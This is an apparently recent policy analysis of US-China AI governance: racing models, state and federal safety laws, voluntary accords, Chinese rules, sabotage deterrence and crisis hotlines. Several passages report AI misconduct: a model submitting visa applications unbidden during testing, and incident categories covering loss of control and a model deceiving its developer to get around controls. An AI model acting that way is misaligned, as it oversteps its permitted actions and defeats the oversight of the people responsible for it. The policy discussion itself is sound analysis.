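Faster patching protects against hackers of every nationality. A 2021 CISA directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Two weeks is too long if AI can turn a published fix into a working attack for about $1,000. The directive also doesn't bind private power or water companies. Congress could set deadlines for them, but small utilities would need money and staff to comply. The useful measure of success is how long the last important system stays unpatched, because the average can look good even if one water plant stays exposed for a year.

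Infrastructure operators also have to plan for hackers who get in anyway. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. An American utility that has automated its controls and no longer has staff who can work manually might take much longer. Regulators can test this by ordering a utility to run part of its network without computers for a day. The drill would be inconvenient, but regulators would learn more from it than from a certificate of compliance.

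Faster adoption of AI by the US military is the main AI measure against the PLA's improving ability to find and strike targets. AI can help American units spot an attack sooner, plan around damaged bases and move before a missile arrives. Hegseth's 30-day rule speeds up delivery but doesn't show whether the software helps in battle.

The Pentagon could adopt AI at two speeds. Software that drafts reports can be deployed as soon as it is secure, while software that recommends targets first needs tests against deception and jamming. Exercises should then compare units with and without the new tools, recording how long each takes to move or fire and how many mistakes it makes. If the units with AI are no faster, the money would be better spent on munitions and ships. Chhabra told the Senate that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times America's.

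## Judging whether domestic governance can contain the instability

Some of the worst harm AI could do to the United States would start in American data centres, and controls on chip sales to China can't prevent it. The main protection against it is domestic governance, meaning the laws, agencies, standards and oversight a country applies to AI within its own borders.

### What a country can contain alone

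AI could destabilise a country in at least five ways, and national rules work much better against some of them than others:

| Harm | What a country can do alone | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and loss of control | Make its own developers test, monitor and report | A system that escapes from a foreign developer |
| Misuse | Require safeguards, and harden likely targets | Open-weight models published abroad |
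| Job loss | Tax the winners, insure wages and pay for retraining | Competition from countries that automate faster |
| Concentrated power | Limit who may command powerful AI | A foreign government's power over its own people |
| Military error | Test its own weapons and keep people in command | How a rival's weapons and commanders react |

An accident is easiest to contain when the developer and the victim are in the same country. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that a model submitted visa applications while Anthropic was testing it. American officials could question Anthropic directly, but they would have no such power over a Chinese developer whose model did the same thing.

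Governments can also respond to job loss without other countries' agreement. Anthropic has proposed wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Saving jobs by slowing AI use at home would be harder, because foreign factories that automated anyway could undercut American ones.

Concentrated power is the one danger that only domestic institutions can contain, because no foreign government will protect Americans from a president or a company with an obedient AI workforce. But the officials who would have to write limits on that power may benefit from leaving it unlimited.

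### How racing lowers safety

Developers in a race have a reason to take fewer precautions than they would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

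Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety level to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of building a working AI. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile:

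s − Δ = s(1 − e)

s = Δ / e

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. The lead is measured relative to the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If doing so would save 15 months, a three-month lead counts as 0.2.

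The same reasoning applies to a national safety law. Suppose enmity is 1 between all companies, two American companies are 0.05 apart, and a Chinese company is 0.2 behind the leader. The leader worries most about its American rival, so it chooses a safety level of 0.05. A law that held both American companies to a safety level of 0.2 would cut the chance of disaster from 95% to 80%, and the Chinese company still couldn't overtake the leader.

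If a stricter law required a safety level of 0.6, the Chinese company could win with a level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster would fall further, to about 60%, but China would have the AI. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster should support the first law and oppose the stricter one.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model behind them is simplified. It assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, which nuclear deterrence gives good reason to doubt. It also treats every precaution as a delay, although some, such as making an agent follow instructions reliably, also make a product easier to sell. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams, unlike those in the model, are unsure of each other's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions over time.

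In this model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. If enmity is 1 and each of two teams has a capability anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% when both teams know both capabilities, compared with 50% when neither team knows even its own. A law that makes developers publish how capable their AI systems are could therefore encourage racing. But it would also help outsiders notice danger in time to act, a benefit the model leaves out.

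### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies and politicians often cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that in 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without the ban. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

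In the article, law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and the lead is worth more to national security than the safety given up.

Abiri argues against a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Since then, however, Chinese models have remained about three months behind for over a year. The American lead is therefore short but not vanishing, and people who expect AI to speed up research will think even three months is worth protecting.

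He is less convincing on the cost of rules. He says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" rather than killing the car industry. Emissions rules gave electric carmakers a market, but a safety audit won't do the same for an AI company, except perhaps among cautious customers such as banks. He also mentions companies that say good governance streamlines their work. That may be true for them, but other companies may not see the same benefit.

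His point about security is stronger. Americans aren't the only ones who benefit from the speed that light regulation allows. A Chinese spy can steal a model that a developer guarded poorly to save time, and anyone can use a published model that helps people make biological weapons.

Supporters of light regulation can reply that a three-month lead leaves little room for delay. How much a rule delays a company depends on which stage of the work it interrupts. Suppose a company produces a new model every three months. If the government takes a month to test each model before release, customers get each one a month late, but researchers can carry on with the next, so the delay never grows beyond a month. If research must stop during testing, each model takes four months instead of three, so the company finishes three models in a year instead of four and loses the whole three-month lead.

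Reporting rules, audits and tests before release therefore threaten the US lead much less than rules that interrupt research. An official who opposes both kinds of rule in the name of beating China should have to explain why.

### State laws and the fight to override them

The main binding rules for American frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

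Washington has repeatedly tried to pre-empt, or override, such laws. The House passed the ten-year ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to one to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) has since proposed that Congress pre-empt them without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

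A single national standard would be simpler, especially for start-ups. But a company that spends billions of dollars on AI can afford to file similar reports in three states. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, frontier developers would save little money, and the public would lose most of the duties that bind those developers.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal ones. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These include unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. Large developers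 would also need a yearly independent audit, and outside assessors would continuously assess the largest five or so.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. The power over internal use matters because the leading companies keep their strongest models in-house.

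The bill has serious gaps. The new Commerce official in charge would have no budget and no power to demand documents after an accident. An earlier draft protected whistleblowers, but the bill doesn't, so an engineer could be fired for reporting a danger. The threshold may also be too high. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, so an American developer could build an equally capable model without having to report to the government.

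Congress would have to pass the bill by early January 2027 or start again. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses that month. This could improve the chances of stricter rules, though Trump could still veto them.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far relied on companies' promises. The order Trump signed in June 2026 lets officials examine new models before release but doesn't let them approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

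On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon, which makes Ergo, isn't on the list. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

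The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and must "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

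The accord could still be useful, because outside auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed or kept quiet about. A company that lied to customers about its audit could also face action under consumer protection law, though one that openly dropped its promise probably couldn't. Each company also picks its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and many of the ratings turned out far too generous.

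The government could do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that official assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. The institute was reviewing a plan that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release but wouldn't let it block any. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The tests would therefore protect the public only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time and developers acted on the results.

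The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials responsible for the accord, adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. After the visa incident, the group warned companies that it wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", and it is building a system for reporting hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

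Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff, go further than an annual audit. They can watch how a company uses its unreleased models and check whether it follows its own safety rules. Anthropic announced in October that it had given this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, though it can ask them to delay publication. Either company could end its arrangement at any time, and the evaluators can't stop a release.

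| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Yes | Only the developer |
| June 2026 order | No | Only the developer |
| White House Accord | No | Only the developer |
| Embedded evaluators | No, only by agreement | Only the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if Congress passes it | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |

### Amodei's speed limit

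At the end of November 2026, Amodei followed his September essay with an outline of a law to make developers slow down. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Officials would have to follow a set procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the blocking power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable, because nobody can yet reliably measure the risk of a new model. An official would sometimes have to stop a product worth billions of dollars on evidence that reasonable experts interpret differently.

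The most original part would slow the use of AI to improve AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to make later models more capable. This would give researchers time to study each model before the company used it to help design the next. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version.

Lifland's group used its forecasting model to estimate what such waits would achieve if they applied to every improvement:

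| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain estimates. Anthropic has also postponed one large training run by six weeks. The group thinks this will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. The group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

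A two-month delay would use up most of a three-month lead over China if Chinese developers didn't wait too. The US would probably lose less than that, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. American companies also have unreleased models, so their lead may be longer than three months. But the same estimates support Lifland's view that a purely American slowdown can't provide enough time. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

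David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that such rules would favour big companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations as about a hundredth of what leading models use. Smaller developers would have to pay for compliance that better-funded ones could easily afford.

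He has a point about the threshold. H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for the 16-bit operations common in training would need about 7 million chip-hours for a run that size. Renting them at $2 to $3 an hour would cost only $14 million to $21 million. But a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss a model like Kimi K3, which can hack into a small company's network. Congress could avoid both problems by using the lower threshold for a quick safety test and reserving audits and embedded evaluators for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI.

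*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks replied to Amodei's September essay by asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that a company can take an inexpensive step alone, but a company that slows down a lot by itself may lose customers to a less careful rival. If competitors instead agreed privately to limit their output, they would risk breaking antitrust law. A law that bound all of them would solve both problems.

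### What Chinese rules cover

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or image generator that could influence public opinion. The agency can keep a service off the market by refusing to register it, a power that no American official has.

The tests are mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with threats to state power and national unity. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to put both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video. The labels help Chinese readers recognise fakes, but a propagandist running an open-weight model can leave them out.

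Strict content controls haven't made Chinese models safe in other ways, as CAISI's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 showed. The registration rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore build a dangerous system for its own research without registering it, and loss of control is most likely to start with such a system.

Chinese officials recognise that danger. A national safety framework published in September 2025 warns about losing control of AI, but it is guidance, not law. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC, China's planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which would presumably include training. Such standards could close the gap for internal models. But the State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 and later dropped it, so the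 promise is weak evidence of when a law will pass.

Party control would make a strict law easier to enforce. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the world's largest, two days before it was due. An American agency that tried something similar would probably spend years in court. If China's leaders decided that a training run was too dangerous, they could stop it the same day.

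Chinese leaders would have to hear about a danger before they could contain it, and party control makes that less likely. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese engineer who finds an alarming fault in a famous company's model has no independent newspaper or court to turn to, and local officials may not want to report bad news to Beijing. No outside body can check how the Party and the PLA use AI.

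Competition weakens Chinese rules too. The first draft of the 2023 rules, published that April, would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, published three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve its accuracy, and added the exemption for models that aren't offered to the public. ChatGPT was then well ahead of anything in China, and fear of falling further behind was probably one reason for the change.

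### What crosses the border anyway

American rules can currently address most of the danger from the newest AI abilities, because American companies develop those abilities first. If Chinese developers take six months to match a model, for six months only American companies can lose control of a model that capable. Good American rules are therefore worth having even if the Chinese government does nothing.

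After that, each country also depends on the other's rules. Suppose each then has a 2% chance per year of causing an accident serious enough to harm both. The combined chance is about 4%. American rules that halved the American risk would reduce the combined chance to about 3%, and even the strictest American rules could not reduce it below 2%.

Misuse crosses borders just as easily. Congress could require American companies that make DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences, as Abiri suggests. But a terrorist could still order from a company in a country without such checks, and a disease released there would spread to America. The best domestic protection against foreign misuse is to make its targets less vulnerable by patching software and preparing hospitals for an outbreak.

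Domestic rules can also protect the American lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a theft that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the chance of disaster from 80% to 95% at an enmity of 1, because the leader would have less room to be careful. A law requiring companies to guard their model weights and report every attempted theft to the government would thus serve both people who fear China and those who fear AI. Congress could pass it separately from the more disputed parts of Amodei's plan.

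No American law can make a Chinese developer more careful, and security rules won't either. Yet in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), within days of agreeing to set up the incident hotline.

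## Reducing the risk of a crisis between the two governments

The United States and China could stumble into a war over AI even if both had excellent domestic laws. An American commander could mistake an accidental blackout for a Chinese attack, or a Chinese leader could wrongly believe that an American laboratory was about to make China's nuclear weapons useless. To reduce the risk of such mistakes, the two governments have to talk to each other, and perhaps accept limits that each can verify.

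### How AI could start a war

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the US and China, so leaders who receive a warning have only minutes to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. AI could give someone in his position more time by analysing the data faster. But a government that believes its rival uses machines to make decisions in seconds may use the time it saves to act sooner.

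A race could also tempt governments to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation, as a precedent, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it could come to see itself as one of those states. Requiring a person to approve each launch doesn't remove the danger if that person sees only the information an AI has selected, since an enemy could deceive the AI. The AI might also misread people. The strategist Kenneth Payne has argued that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

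Hacking creates a different problem because the victim often can't tell what caused the damage. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that governments may increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts. The Chinese hackers already inside American infrastructure make this mistake more likely, though they have not caused outages, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. If an AI agent accidentally shut down a power or water network during a dispute over Taiwan, American officials would suspect Beijing.

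Even good analysts would often be wrong when they called an AI incident an attack. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 serious AI incidents are deliberate attacks and the rest are accidents, and that analysts classify 90% of each correctly. They would recognise nine of the attacks but also mistake 99 accidents for attacks, so only about 8% of the incidents they called attacks would be real attacks.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes these risks worse. A government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military systems. Fear of a coming breakthrough is dangerous even if unfounded. Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, but Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who fear that one could may be quick to fire in a crisis.

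### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed turning this fear into a source of stability. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes on data centres. Because all the governments would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, since AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

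The threat resembles the penalty that would make restraint worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 12 and mutual restraint 10. Let q be the chance that a rival both finds the project and stops it, and suppose that a government whose project is wrecked gets 5. Racing alone is then worth

12(1 − q) + 5q = 12 − 7q

which is less than 10 if q is above about 29%. A bigger prize makes deterrence much harder:

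| Value of succeeding alone | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 12 | 29% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of stopping the project, the rival would need about a 97% chance of finding it and a 97% chance of stopping it once found. The threat would therefore be weakest against a government that expects AGI to be decisive, which is the government that most needs to be deterred. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that a winner-takes-all prize replaces deterrence with an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the rival can.

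#### Seeing the project

A government can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Satellites can find a giant data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or improving the next model. A modest secret project might go undetected. Frontier projects today involve thousands of people and spies have many ways in, as supporters of this kind of deterrence can point out. But the security that would stop China from stealing American model weights would also stop it from seeing what American companies were doing. A country that wanted this kind of deterrence would have to reveal some of its progress on purpose.

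The rival also has to know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI companies improve their models every week. They already use AI to write most of their code, so a nervous official in Beijing could claim that the bid for dominance had begun. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, argued in April 2025 that the scheme needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

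#### Being able to disrupt it

Sabotage may delay a rival's AI project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2009, and Iran replaced them. An AI company could restore its model from a backup and continue at another site. Unless the attacker could destroy large numbers of chips, it would have to break in repeatedly, and the defenders would learn from each attack.

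A short delay could still matter in a close race. If the leader is three months ahead, an attack that stops its work for four months puts the follower in front. But this gives the follower a reason to attack even when nobody is close to dominance. The United States is ahead and has most of the chips, so it would lose more if sabotage became normal.

#### Limiting escalation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These steps would help, but a missile that hit a data centre in Tennessee would still be an attack on American soil, and the building might also run software for hospitals.

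Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, because the attacker can deny it and the victim can pretend to believe the denial. But it is also hard to tell from an accident, so if faulty cooling ruined a Chinese training run, Beijing might blame Washington and retaliate. Supporters can answer that President Kennedy accepted this kind of danger over Cuba, but he had photographs of the missiles. A president acting on a disputed estimate of how fast a model was improving would have much weaker evidence.

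The proposal is therefore more useful as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

### What the governments have agreed

The two countries' oldest and narrowest agreement of this kind dates from November 2024, six months after officials held their first AI talks in Geneva. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement doesn't cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response. Sun Chenghao, another of the Tsinghua scholars, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He suggests that the two sides examine each step of the process, agree on red lines, and invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle.

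Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xiao and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos model helped bring this about. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials first treated the model's hacking abilities as hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools from China while Chinese networks stayed exposed. Beijing therefore has a selfish reason to want crisis communication, which makes its interest more believable.

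At the Washington meeting in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The official Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), adds that the AI dialogue would meet again in November. Neither government appears to have confirmed that this meeting took place.

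The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. The two sides' accounts overlap only partly:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military crisis communication (September) | Faster work | A memorandum "as soon as possible" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Still "AI" |
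| Human control (Shenzhen) | No major military action by AI alone | Xi wants AI always under human control, with no mention of weapons |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen) | Trump's phrase in an interview | Not mentioned |

The account of the military promise comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke on television the next day. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link would break the first version but probably not the second. The report by Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no military pledge. Neither government has explained how the understanding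 would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Reports of an agreement on "minimum guardrails" have even weaker support. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview in which Trump said that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that he and Xi hadn't discussed the definition. Without a text or Chinese confirmation, officials should treat the phrase as a remark by Trump, not as an agreement.

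American and Chinese accounts have differed on other subjects too. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that after the May meeting, the White House said the leaders had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, but China did not affirm that goal in its statements. It is safest to count only results that appear in both governments' published accounts. The main ones for the year are the incident channel and the promise of a military memorandum.

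### Trump's opposition to global rules

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours after that, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts Trump's statements with Bessent's private proposal of the incident channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng that same week.

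The two positions are compatible if Trump accepts warnings between governments but not limits on American companies. That would allow a hotline and joint work on testing. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A treaty restricting training would require Trump or a later president to accept limits on American companies.

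China is more willing to endorse global rules, but it is also building institutions it can lead. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing could therefore support international governance and still refuse to admit foreign inspectors.

### Telling a working channel from a symbolic one

A hotline is useful only if somebody with authority answers it. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet leaders could have thought the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

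China has a poorer record of answering calls. It suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to withhold communication to show displeasure, which makes these channels least reliable in a crisis.

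Anyone can judge the new AI channel by asking four questions:

| Question | What a working channel would have | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Named officials on duty day and night | None |
| What triggers a warning? | A written list of incidents | Only "serious incidents" |
| Do they practise? | Regular tests, some unannounced | None |
| Have they used it? | A warning sent during a real incident | None |

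EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no public account of what would happen after an alert. Some details may be secret, and two months is a short time to build such a system, so the empty column doesn't prove that the channel is only symbolic. It would be a bad sign if the column were still empty after the leaders' fourth meeting, due in Miami in December, and another six months of work.

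Another weakness of the channel is that Bessent and He Lifeng, who negotiated it, mainly handle economic policy, not military affairs. If an American agent damaged a Chinese radar network, a message from the Treasury might not reach the right general in time. For that reason, the military memorandum could matter more than the AI channel.

Washington also can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard of. California's usual 15-day reporting deadline is far too long if an American company's AI agent is running out of control in a Chinese bank's systems. A useful drill would start inside an American AI company and measure how many hours it takes to reach an official in Beijing by phone.

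Beijing will also have to decide whether to believe what it is told, since a government that had launched an attack would deny it. A warning is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would have no reason to send one then. Evidence the other side can check, such as the addresses an agent used, would also help. Officials will hesitate to share such details with a rival that might exploit them, so they should agree in advance on what a warning must include at a minimum.

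### What a stronger agreement would need

The most complete design for a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models.

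Those limits are strict. Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3 took 24 times as much computing as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing some benefits of AI and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

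A low limit makes cheating harder to detect. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 700,000 hours to reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 of them could exceed it in about a month. If the 50,000 chips that Nvidia at first couldn't find at Megaspeed were H100s, they could do it in 14 hours. The coalition would therefore have to find nearly all the large groups of chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose combining mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence and short-notice inspections.

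Better methods would also weaken the ceiling. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, then in less than two years a legal training run could produce a model as capable as K3. The proposal therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Such research is much harder to police than data centres, because two researchers can develop an idea on a whiteboard and an inspector would have to rely on interviews and informants to find out.

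Some of what the two governments would want to know is already visible:

| What a government would want to know | Can it check now? |
|---|---|
| Where the rival's largest data centres are | Mostly, from satellite images and power supplies |
| How many AI chips its factories make | Roughly, and more precisely with inspectors at the gates |
| Where the chips already sold are | Only partly, because of smuggling and resale |
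| Whether chips are training a model or serving users | Not reliably without access to the data centre |
| Whether researchers have found a better method | No, apart from spies and informants |
| Whether a person really controls a nuclear launch | No |

The best precedent for counting chips is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and check what came out. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could check what leaves them in a similar way. China would probably object that the count would show Washington how well its export controls were working, and it would want something in return, such as more chips.

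The nuclear promise is at the bottom of the table, but it can still be worth making. The two governments are probably in an assurance game, since neither gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war by mistake. The promise is least dependable if one side comes to fear a disarming strike, so both sides also need forces that can survive an attack.

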